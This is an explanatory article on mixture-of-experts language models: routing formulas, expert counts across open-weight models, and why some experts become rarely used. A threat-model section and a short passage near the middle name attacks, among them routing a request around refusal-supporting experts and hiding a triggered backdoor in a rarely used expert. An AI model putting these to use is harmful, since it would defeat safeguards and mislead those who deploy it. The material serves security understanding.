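# Mixture-of-experts language models: how tokens are routed to experts, why some experts are rarely used, and what follows for security

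## What a mixture-of-experts language model is

A mixture-of-experts language model runs only a small part of itself on each piece of text. Most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in many parallel networks called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts to run on each word or word fragment. This design lets developers build a very large model without running all of it on every word. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as standard in large language models.

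The same authors note that, without some countermeasure, routers usually send nearly everything to a few experts and rarely use the others. Developers have several countermeasures, but none is perfect. Security researchers have therefore asked what an attacker can do when a model's behaviour on a given word depends on the few experts the router picks for it.

### One feed-forward network becomes many

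A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer until it can predict the next token from it. The vector between two layers is called the token's hidden state. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32 layers, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

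Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward network then processes each position's hidden state separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models, gives its simplest form:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \cdot x)$$

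Here $x$ is the hidden state. The matrix $W_1$ maps it to a longer vector, ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. Mixtral uses a variant called SwiGLU, which has a third matrix. Its version expands the vector from 4,096 entries to 14,336 and then reduces it to 4,096 again. A dense model has one such network in each layer and applies it to every token.

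A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ of them, the experts $E_1$ to $E_N$. They usually have the same shape but always have different weights. In front of them stands the router. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the standard router in open-weight models is a single linear map: it multiplies the hidden state by one matrix and so produces $N$ scores, one for each expert. The $K$ experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up what they produce:

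$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} E_j^{\mathrm{shared}}(x)$$

$S(x)$ is the set of the $K$ selected experts, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight, $g_i(x)$, before summing. The second sum covers $M$ shared experts, which run on every token, though many models have none. The layer adds $y$ to the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer.

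*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral, a model in which $N$ is 8, $K$ is 2 and there are no shared experts. Suppose the router gives its highest scores to experts 3 and 6, with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The output is then 0.7 times what expert 3 computes plus 0.3 times what expert 6 computes, and the other six experts contribute nothing. Models differ in how they turn scores into a selection and into gate weights, but they all use a weighted sum.

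Every layer has its own router and its own experts. Mixtral, with eight experts per layer, has 32 routers and 256 experts in total, and each token passes through 64 of those experts. Mistral AI trained the experts and routers together on text from the open web, and any division of labour among the experts came out of that training rather than from assigning them subjects such as law or chemistry. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses "expert" in an unrelated sense, for whole models that are each trained for one field, such as mathematics or coding, and whose abilities the company then transfers into a single model.

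Recent models modify parts of the plain scheme. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash of the token's vocabulary number determines the experts, so the surrounding text does not affect the choice. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, saves computation by shortening the vector that its routed experts receive. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router reads the full hidden state of 7,168 entries, and a matrix compresses that state to 3,584 entries for the selected experts. Another matrix then expands their combined output back to full length. The two shared experts work on the full vector.

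### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts unused on any one token, so it has two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter in the model, while the active count includes only those used to process a single token. *Mixtral of Experts*, Mistral AI's announcement of its Mixtral model, reports 46.7 billion total parameters and 12.9 billion active ones.

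Jiang and colleagues publish the dimensions needed to check both figures. One expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million parameters. Eight experts in each of 32 layers make 45.1 billion. Attention, the vocabulary tables and the routers account for the remaining 1.6 billion, and every token passes through those. A token uses two experts in eight, so its active parameters are 1.6 billion plus a quarter of 45.1 billion, which gives 12.9 billion. Mixtral is called "8x7B" but has fewer than 56 billion parameters, because it has eight experts in place of each feed-forward block of the older Mistral 7B and only one copy of the rest.

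The number of active parameters reflects how much arithmetic a token requires, but it is a poor measure of memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts and the operator has to keep them all loaded. Mistral AI's announcement claims that Mixtral runs at the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. The Mixtral paper qualifies this claim, noting that memory use depends on the total of 47 billion parameters and that routing adds overhead, which matters less when the server handles many tokens at once. Large models do not fit on one processor, so operators commonly place different experts of a layer on different processors, which is called expert parallelism. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, so an even split would put 112 on each of eight processors, or 28 on each of 32.

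The best controlled evidence on whether the extra memory is worth it comes from Li, Rothermel and colleagues. They trained more than 2,000 models, varying the number and size of the experts while holding the active feed-forward parameters fixed. Quality improved as the total grew, up to the largest ratio they tried, which was 128 times as many total feed-forward parameters as active ones. Splitting a dense network into smaller pieces and running all of them on every token made the models worse, so the gain seems to come from the added parameters rather than the splitting. Their models had at most 300 million active parameters, far below commercial scale. At the two smallest sizes, the mixture-of-experts models performed worse than dense ones until they were trained on more data.

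### From 1991 to DeepSeekMoE

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with the help of the coding assistant Codex, traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues, which predates the transformer. In that paper, a gating network weighted the outputs of several small networks, the experts, according to the input, so that each expert could fit a different region of the data. All the experts usually ran on every input, so a model with twice as many experts needed about twice as much computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues avoided this increase by running only the few experts with the highest scores. This created a new problem, because an expert that does not run on a token also learns nothing from it.

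Google's GShard (2020) applied the method to the transformer. It put experts in every other layer, sent each token to two experts in each of those layers, and trained a multilingual model of more than 600 billion parameters on 2,048 of Google's TPU processors. Switch Transformer simplified this to one expert per token, which reduces the traffic between processors. Li, Rothermel and colleagues find that running a single expert performs worse than the trend across their other configurations would predict, and later models have mostly run several. Mixtral changed the mechanism little. According to Li's survey, it was important because it took the design from large private clusters to an open-weight model that outsiders could download, run and fine-tune.

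DeepSeekMoE, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, made two changes that influenced most later designs. First, it split the experts into smaller ones and ran more of them per token, which gave the router more combinations to choose from. A layer that runs 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible pairs. If the developer splits each expert into four and runs 8 of 32, each token still uses the same number of parameters, but the router can choose among about 10.5 million combinations. Second, DeepSeekMoE added shared experts to this scheme, on the reasoning that they could hold the knowledge every token needs, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it.

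Nearly all developers have adopted small experts, but they remain divided on shared ones. Alibaba dropped shared experts from Qwen3-235B-A22B. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that adding one left quality the same or slightly worse in every configuration they tried. DeepSeek and Moonshot still include them in their 2026 models, possibly for reasons other than quality. According to Li's survey, DeepSeek-V2 computes its shared experts while tokens are in transit between processors, which makes use of time otherwise spent waiting.

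### Open-weight models compared

The number of experts per layer rose about a hundredfold between Mixtral and the models of 2026. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of three models of moderate size, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page gives Moonshot's own figures for its largest model. The figure of one shared expert for Kimi K2 comes from a wiki, AgentWiki's *Moonshot Kimi K2*. The parameter counts for Qwen3-235B-A22B are the rounded ones in its name, where "A" stands for active.

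| Model | Routed experts per layer (N) | Selected per token (K) | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts idle on a token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 46.7B | 12.9B | 75% | Mistral AI |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0 | 20.9B | 3.6B | 87.5% | *Pruning and Distilling* |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7B | 2.4B | 90.6% | *Pruning and Distilling* |
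| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5B | 3.3B | 93.8% | *Pruning and Distilling* |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 235B | 22B | 93.8% | Li |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 1 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 97.9% | Li; AgentWiki |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 284B | 13B | 97.7% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6T | 49B | 98.4% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8T | 104B | 98.2% | Hugging Face |

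The share of experts left idle is one minus K/N. A layer that runs 8 of 64 experts therefore leaves 87.5 per cent idle, as does gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b runs 4 of 128. The card for Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5* series lists 8 of 384 for the Pro version, which has 1.02 trillion parameters. Kimi K2 also runs 8 of 384.

An expert can be idle on most tokens without being underused. If Kimi K2's router spread its choices evenly, each expert in a layer would run on one token in 48, or about ten times in a 500-token prompt. Real routers are less even, and an expert is underused when it runs on a smaller share of tokens than K/N, the share it would get under an even spread.

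The share of idle experts also overstates how much of the model is unused on a given token. Kimi K3 runs 1.8 per cent of its routed experts on a token but 3.7 per cent of its parameters. By the dimensions on its model card, the 16 selected experts, summed over the layers, account for roughly 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. More than half of its active parameters are therefore in attention, shared experts and other parts that run regardless of the router. In Mixtral, the selected experts account for nearly nine tenths of the active parameters. By this measure, an attack that steers or disables routed experts acts on a smaller share of the active computation in Kimi K3 than in Mixtral, though parameter counts alone cannot show how much those experts matter to any particular behaviour.

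A model with fewer total parameters can outperform a larger one. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, beat the base version of DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to better architecture, data and training.

### What an attacker can reach

Attacks on these models assume very different levels of access, so a result that holds for one kind of attacker often has little relevance to another.

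A query attacker sends text to a model that somebody else runs, and sees the replies and perhaps how long they take. The attacker cannot access the router's scores or the weights, but the text determines the hidden states, so the attacker influences which experts run. On a busy server, the attacker's tokens may also share processors with those of other customers. The operator can filter the requests, log them or close the account.

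A weight holder is an attacker who has a copy of the model's parameters and can run the model at will. This attacker can record every routing decision, switch off chosen experts, or retrain some of them, and no operator can stop it. Getting the parameters of a closed model would require theft or an insider, but an open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone with enough hardware. Hardware is a real limit only for the largest models. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes for its weights alone, whereas gpt-oss-20b needs around 10 gigabytes.

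A redistributor alters a model and passes it on, for instance by uploading it as an improved or compressed version of a well-known one. This puts anyone who downloads the model and builds on it at risk. The redistributor needs the original weights but not access to the victims' machines, and the change must survive any testing or further training the victims do.

Some attacks combine these positions. An attacker can download an open-weight model, search for a harmful input with full view of the router, and then send that input to a company that serves the same model to the public, where the attacker can only enter text. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how closely the company's copy matches the attacker's.

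## How the router scores and selects experts

Most models use top-K routing, which runs the K experts with the highest scores. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls it the de facto strategy in modern language models. Most alternatives change one of its steps.

### One routing decision

Each row of the router's matrix is a vector $e_i$ that belongs to one expert. The expert's raw score is the dot product of that row and the hidden state $x$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

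$$h_i = x \cdot e_i$$

Scoring the experts takes little computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 384 routed experts per layer and hidden states of 5,120 entries. Each of its routers therefore has about 2 million parameters, one eighteenth as many as a single expert.

Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and the raw scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. A softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

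$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

This gives 0.571, 0.210, 0.190 and 0.028. The router keeps the two highest, so experts 1 and 2 run. Their values add up to only 0.781, and many routers renormalise them, which means dividing each by that sum. The gate weights are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the layer's output is

$$y = 0.731\,E_1(x) + 0.269\,E_2(x)$$

Expert 3 scored almost as high as expert 2 and contributes nothing.

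Other routers use the weights 0.571 and 0.210 without renormalising them. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes the layer this way. The routed experts then contribute less when the scores are close together. With four equal scores, for example, the two selected weights would add up to only 0.5.

A router can also select first and apply the softmax afterwards, to the selected scores alone. The result is the same as with renormalising, because the sum over all N experts cancels:

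$$\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{h_j}}$$

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, selected the experts before applying the softmax. They set every unselected score to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those experts a gate weight of zero. The order affects how the router learns, but later papers are often imprecise about it. Fedus and colleagues present the 2017 layer with a softmax over all the experts. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes a softmax over all the experts and then an implementation that applies it only to the top K.

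### Why the output can jump

If the third score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, expert 3 overtakes expert 2 and is selected in its place. The gate weights become 0.711 for expert 1 and 0.289 for expert 3. Expert 2's weight falls from more than a quarter to zero, although its own score has not changed.

With renormalised weights, the output stays exactly the same while the third score rises from 0.9 towards 1.0, since that score does not enter the formula. When it passes 1.0, the output changes at once by

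$$0.269\,\bigl(E_3(x) - E_2(x)\bigr)$$

When an input crosses the boundary where the router swaps one expert for another, the output can jump, however small the step across. The size of the jump depends on the gate weight involved and how much the two experts' outputs differ. If the two experts compute nearly the same thing, the swap has little effect. An ordinary feed-forward network has no such boundaries, so a small enough change in its input always produces a small change in its output.

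Of the K selected experts, the one at the boundary has the lowest gate weight. Renormalised weights add up to 1, so its weight is at most 1/K, which is a half when K is 2 and a sixteenth when K is 16. Running more experts therefore limits each swap to a smaller share of the total weight. But every layer has its own boundaries, and a swap in one layer changes the hidden states that all later routers receive.

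Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged that their method created "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen them cause problems in practice. Later developers did run into instability, and Fedus and colleagues attributed some of theirs to abrupt routing decisions, made worse by low numerical precision. A 32-expert model failed to train when they used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, throughout. When they computed only the router in 32-bit precision, the model matched the quality of full 32-bit training and kept the speed of bfloat16.

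While training its much larger V4 models, DeepSeek traced spikes in the loss to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and found that routing seemed to make those values worse. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that selecting experts with the model's parameters from some steps earlier, while computing everything else with the current ones, helped. This method added about 20 per cent to training time while it was on, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a spike. The company says it does not fully understand why the method works, so it is unclear whether jumps at selection boundaries caused the spikes.

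### Which parts learn from a token

Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the model's prediction error) changes with that parameter. In the four-expert example, experts 1 and 2 receive gradients scaled by their gate weights. Experts 3 and 4 did not run, so they receive no gradient from this token.

The router's case is less simple. The selection step itself passes on no gradient, because a tiny change in a score almost always leaves the list of selected experts as it was. The router can learn from the prediction task only through the gate weights. Write $a_i$ for the rate at which the loss changes with expert i's gate weight. It is negative when giving that expert more weight would improve the prediction. With renormalised weights and K = 2, the gradient on the first expert's score is

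$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = g_1 g_2 (a_1 - a_2) = 0.197\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

The second expert's score gets the same gradient with the opposite sign, and the scores of experts 3 and 4 get a gradient of zero. So the router learns only by comparing the experts that ran, and it learns nothing from the token if both were equally helpful.

Without renormalising, the unselected scores stay in the denominator of the softmax, so they do receive a gradient. For an unselected expert j it is

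$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = -\,p_j \sum_{i \in S} p_i a_i$$

Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both −1, so both selected experts helped. The gradient is then 0.149 for expert 3's score and 0.022 for expert 4's. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers both scores. If the selected experts had made the prediction worse, training would have raised both scores. Either way, the formula includes only the selected experts' performance, so the adjustment would be the same even if expert 3 would have done better than both of them. This is one of the conditions for routing collapse, in which a few experts end up with nearly all the tokens. Developers often add a balancing loss, which can adjust the scores of all experts whatever the order of the steps.

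When K is 1, the router can't learn from the task if the softmax is applied after selection. The softmax then gives the one selected expert a weight of 1 whatever its score, so changing the score doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. This explains why Shazeer and colleagues, who applied the softmax after selection, expected routing to need at least two experts per token. Fedus and colleagues kept the softmax over all the experts in Switch Transformer, which let the router learn while selecting one expert per token. In the example, expert 1's gate weight stays at 0.571, and its score receives a gradient of 0.245 times $a_1$.

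Fedus and colleagues compared sending each token to one expert with sending it to two, using models with 128 experts per layer, and measured how long each model took to reach a set quality. With the tightest cap on how many tokens an expert could process, the one-expert model took 62.8 hours and the two-expert model 80.1. With the loosest cap, the two-expert model was faster, at 68.7 hours against 72.8. The two-expert model also did twice as much expert computation per token, which put it at a disadvantage when measured by time. Li and colleagues compared models with equal computation per token, so the weak result they reported for a single expert does not have this problem.

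They suggest, without having tested it, that this happens because with one expert per token, each token updates only one row of the router's matrix, so the rows cannot adjust to each other. But if the softmax covers all the experts and the router does not renormalise, every row receives a gradient even with one expert per token.

### Scores that do not compete

Under a softmax, raising one expert's score lowers the values of all the others. In V3, DeepSeek replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-h})$, which converts each raw score separately to a number between 0 and 1. The model then selects the top K experts and renormalises their values (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The V4 models replace the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function, $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{h})}$. The three functions give the following values for the four-expert example.

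| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Softmax | 0.571 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.028 |
| Gate weight from softmax | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.269 |
| Gate weight from sigmoid | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root of softplus | 1.458 | 1.146 | 1.114 | 0.560 |
| Gate weight from square root of softplus | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0 | 0 |

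All three functions rise with the raw score, so experts 1 and 2 are selected each time. The gate weights differ, though, and with a sigmoid expert 2 gets nearly half the total weight. If expert 3 replaced expert 2, the layer's output would jump by 0.454 times the difference between the two experts' outputs, instead of 0.269 times.

The sigmoid also flattens out at high scores. Raw scores of 6 and 8 become 0.998 and almost exactly 1, so two strong matches end up with nearly the same score. The V4 function keeps them further apart, at 2.45 and 2.83.

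There is little direct evidence on whether softmax or sigmoid is better. *Finedeep* (2025) compared the two in one model and found that sigmoid gave better predictions and benchmark results, which the paper explains by the lack of competition between experts. However, Finedeep splits a dense model into experts and runs all of them, so the result may not apply to a router that selects only a few.

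*Router Prior Bias* (2026) compares two sparse models that both select 6 of 64 experts and have two shared ones. Moonlight-16B-A3B scores experts with a sigmoid, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses a softmax. On a set of mathematics problems, Moonlight used its experts much less evenly. Its deviations from an even spread added up to 0.54, compared with 0.14 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The paper names the scoring method as a possible explanation but does not isolate its effect. The two models also differ in how they keep the load even during training, which seems at least as likely a cause.

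### Selecting by more than the score

Several developers leave the scores alone and change how the router selects from them. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to each score before selecting the top K:

$$H_i = h_i + \varepsilon_i \cdot \mathrm{softplus}(x \cdot w_i)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution, and a second learned vector, $w_i$, sets the amount of noise for each expert. If the noise in the four-expert example had a standard deviation of 0.1, expert 3 would overtake expert 2 about 24 per cent of the time, so an expert just below the boundary would still get some tokens to learn from.

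DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's sigmoid score $s_i$. Training raises the bias for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. The router selects the K experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$ but calculates the gate weights from $s_i$ alone. In the example, a bias of 0.03 would raise expert 3 from 0.711 to 0.741, enough to displace expert 2 at 0.731, but its gate weight would still come from 0.711. Two experts tied at the selection boundary have equal sums but may have quite different scores, so a swap can change the gate weights abruptly too, and the limit of 1/K no longer applies.

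DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also accepts images, keeps separate biases for text and image tokens, so a text token and an image token with identical hidden states could in principle go to different experts.

Hardware can also restrict which experts the router selects. Li describes how DeepSeek-V2 limited each token to experts on a small number of devices to reduce the traffic between them. DeepSeek-V3 similarly limited each token to four nodes, which are servers with eight processors each, because data moved about 3.2 times as fast within a node as between nodes. The router ranks the nodes by the sum of the two highest expert scores on each, then selects the token's eight routed experts from the top four nodes.

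Limiting how many nodes a token can be sent to can exclude the expert with the highest score. Suppose that experts 1 and 4 in the example are on one node, experts 2 and 3 are on another, and the token can be sent to only one node. The sigmoid scores total 1.150 on the first node and 1.442 on the second, so the token goes to experts 2 and 3, and expert 1 does not run despite having the highest score. The V4 models dropped the limit after DeepSeek redesigned how it spreads the work over processors.

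The first three layers of the V4 models use hash routing, which selects experts by the token's vocabulary number alone, so changes in the hidden state cannot affect the selection. Replacing the token can change the experts completely, however, and anyone who knows the hash function can work out the result in advance. DeepSeek may already have abandoned the method, since all the feed-forward layers of V4.1-Flash use its standard learned routing.

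Some designs let the number of experts vary by token. For example, a router could run every expert whose softmax value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the example token would use two experts, while a token with four equal scores would use all four. Another method keeps K fixed but adds empty slots to the options, so a token with an empty slot in its top K needs less computation. Li's survey treats variable counts as a recent branch of work outside the main line of development. The difficulties it lists include controlling the average amount of computation, avoiding occasional very slow responses and keeping training stable.

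### Choosing for many tokens at once

All the rules so far route each token separately, so nothing in the selection itself stops every token from going to the same expert. The alternative is to decide for a whole batch together. Sun (2025), in *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, writes this as an optimisation problem. For T tokens and N experts, let $z_{ti}$ be 1 if token t goes to expert i and 0 otherwise:

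$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{ti}\, z_{ti} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i} z_{ti} \le K, \qquad \sum_{t} z_{ti} \le \frac{KT}{N}$$

The first condition limits each token to K experts, and the second limits each expert to an even share of the tokens. For example, with two tokens, two experts and K = 1, token A might score 0.9 for expert 1 and 0.8 for expert 2, while token B scores 0.8 for expert 1 and 0.1 for expert 2. Ordinary routing sends both tokens to expert 1. The best balanced assignment sends B to expert 1, so A has to go to expert 2 even though it scores higher for expert 1. This assignment has a total score of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the opposite assignment.

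BASE layers, a method from 2021, solve a balanced assignment problem of this kind during training. Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets even loads more simply. It reverses the selection: each expert takes the C tokens that score highest for it. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) gives the number as

$$C = \frac{cT}{N}$$

where c is the average number of experts per token. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts and c = 2, every expert takes exactly 250 tokens. The loads are equal from the first step of training, so the developer does not need a balancing loss.

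The number of experts per token is no longer fixed. A token may go to several experts or to none, in which case it gets no contribution from the routed experts in that layer. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* reports that both cases are common. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, counts this flexibility as an advantage because tokens differ in how much processing they need. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) notes the method's strong results but lists the uneven coverage of tokens as a possible drawback.

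Expert choice suits training because the whole text is available from the start. It works less well in a chatbot, whose model generates text one token at a time. Suppose an expert takes 250 tokens from a text of 1,000. Whether it takes the token at position 400 depends on how many of the other 999 score higher, but 600 of those come later and have not been generated yet. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) therefore describes this selection as non-causal. It also creates a mismatch between training and use, since later tokens can influence how the model processes earlier ones only in training. Pooling the tokens of several users would supply more candidates, but then one user's text could affect another's results, which an attacker could exploit.

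*Mixture-of-Depths* uses the same kind of selection to decide which tokens pass through a layer and which skip it, and it tests two ways to let the model make this decision from the current token alone. One adds a training loss that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest. The other trains a small separate network to predict whether a token will be selected. With either method, the loads are only roughly equal, because a fixed threshold does not guarantee that exactly C tokens pass it.

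Developers can also use expert choice only in the parts of a model that see the whole text. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. In one conversion of T5, Komatsuzaki and colleagues used expert choice in the encoder and ordinary top-K routing in the decoder. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert choice to models that refine many positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right. Most large language models write from left to right, and Li's survey gives this as the reason neither expert choice nor BASE layers replaced top-K routing in them.

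## Why some experts end up rarely used

Researchers describe experts as unused, inactive, cold or dormant, but do not always mean the same thing. An expert is idle on a token when the router does not select it for that token. By design, 120 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B are idle on any given token. A task-underused expert runs on far fewer tokens of one dataset than an even spread would give it, but may run often on other data. A dead expert runs on almost no tokens of any data, so its parameters take up memory and do almost nothing.

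The terms are easy to mix up. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026), for example, uses "dormant" for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that get a low score on a token although they hold knowledge relevant to it. Such an expert is not used for that token, but it could still be one of the most frequently used in its layer.

Attacks on these models also depend on different kinds of disuse. To steer a model around the experts that support refusal, an attacker only needs the router to leave them idle on the tokens of a harmful request. Attacks that alter routing through small input changes, or recover text from routing traces, depend on which experts are idle on each token. Overloading a server depends on uneven load on the attacker's own text, which must send many tokens to the same few experts. A backdoor in a rarely used expert requires low usage on the victim's task, so that the planted behaviour stays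 hidden, and a trigger that makes the router select that expert. A dead expert might also suit a backdoor, but none of these attacks requires one.

### How a small lead grows

Researchers noticed early that unaided routers favour a few experts. Li and colleagues cite papers by Eigen and colleagues (2014) and Bengio and colleagues (2016) for this. The extreme case is called routing collapse, for which *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues.

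Some experts end up rarely used because of a feedback loop. According to *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, experts that receive more inputs early in training get more informative gradients. They therefore produce useful outputs sooner, which makes the router more likely to choose them again.

A small invented example shows how fast this can go. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and the router selects one of them for each token. Scores vary from token to token, but A's are higher on average by a gap of $d$, and A's share of the tokens is

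$$s_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose also that an expert's average score rises by 0.2 for every 100 tokens it processes, because it becomes better at processing them. With a gap of 0.2, A receives 550 of the first 1,000 tokens and B receives 450. A's score rises by 1.1 and B's by 0.9, which widens the gap to 0.4.

| Batch of 1,000 tokens | Gap before the batch | Tokens to A | Tokens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
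| 1 | 0.20 | 550 | 450 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 599 | 401 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 689 | 311 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 825 | 175 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 945 | 55 |
| 6 | 4.63 | 990 | 10 |

B improves in every batch but still loses nearly all its tokens, because A improves faster. While the gap $d$ is small, A gets about 500$d$ more tokens than B in each batch, and these extra tokens widen the gap by another $d$, doubling it. If both experts learned half as fast, the gap would grow by half in each batch. The collapse would come later, but it would still happen unless the two experts were exactly tied.

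The example assumes that whatever A learns raises its score on every token equally. If training on code only raised A's scores on code, B could take the lead on other text, and each expert would end up with its own share of the tokens. The same loop can therefore lead to a useful division of labour or to collapse, depending on how much training on one kind of token raises an expert's scores on other kinds.

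He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, write down the gradient side of the loop. If $p_i$ is the usage of expert i and $Z_i(x)$ is the gradient it would receive from token x, its average gradient over all tokens is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[Z_i(x) \mid i \in S(x)\right]$$

An expert that runs on 0.5 per cent of tokens learns from one twenty-fifth as many tokens as an expert that runs on 12.5 per cent. The difference in how far the two experts' parameters move may be smaller, because common training algorithms such as Adam rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size. But the rarely used expert's gradients are still noisier, because they are averaged over fewer tokens.

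Training on the prediction task does not reliably bring a neglected expert back into use, because the router learns only from the performance of the experts that ran. *VER* (2025), which studies a vision model for robots, reaches the same conclusion.

A balancing loss can send every expert the same number of tokens without making them equally good. Teng, Li and Wen (2026) argue in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that even then, experts the router ranks lower get weaker training signals and stay worse. They tested this by forcing models to use middle-ranked experts in place of the router's first choices. A training method that gave more weight to experts with high losses reduced the resulting damage by 4.3 per cent. This modest reduction suggests that most of the damage came from something else, perhaps from experts that were competent but unsuited to those tokens.

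### When hidden states cluster around the experts

Chi and colleagues described a related failure in 2022, which they called representation collapse. The hidden states of different tokens drift towards the expert vectors, the rows $e_i$ of the router's matrix, until they cluster around them. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis from Imperial College London, calls these rows centroids, the usual word for the centres of clusters.

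The scoring formula shows where the pull comes from. Since each score is $h_i = x \cdot e_i$, the part of the hidden state's gradient that passes through the router is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\, e_i$$

The gradient that reaches a token's hidden state through the router is always a weighted sum of expert vectors. In Mixtral, it can therefore push a hidden state of 4,096 entries in only eight independent directions. If this push dominates, tokens that go to the same expert become more alike, and the model loses information that distinguishes them. Gradients also reach the hidden state through the experts, and these can point in many other directions, so tokens tend to cluster in this way but do not always do so.

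A developer who watches only the load on each expert could miss this failure, because eight clusters of equal size, one around each expert vector, would give every expert the same number of tokens.

### Measures of unevenness

Suppose a layer with eight experts processes 400 tokens and selects two experts for each. That makes 800 selections, or an average load of 100 per expert. Suppose the actual loads are 250, 150, 120, 100, 80, 60, 30 and 10.

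An expert's usage is its load divided by the number of tokens. Usage here ranges from 2.5 per cent for the least busy expert to 62.5 per cent for the busiest, with an average of K/N, or 25 per cent.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. Here the standard deviation is 71, so the coefficient is 0.71. It would be zero if all the loads were equal, and it would reach its maximum of $\sqrt{N/K-1}$, which is 1.73 in this layer, if the same two experts ran on every token.

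The ratio of maximum to mean load is 250 divided by 100, or 2.5. Its maximum is N/K, reached when one expert processes every token. Operators care about this ratio because the layer has to wait for its busiest processor.

Some researchers prefer usage entropy. If $q_i$ is expert i's share of all selections, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

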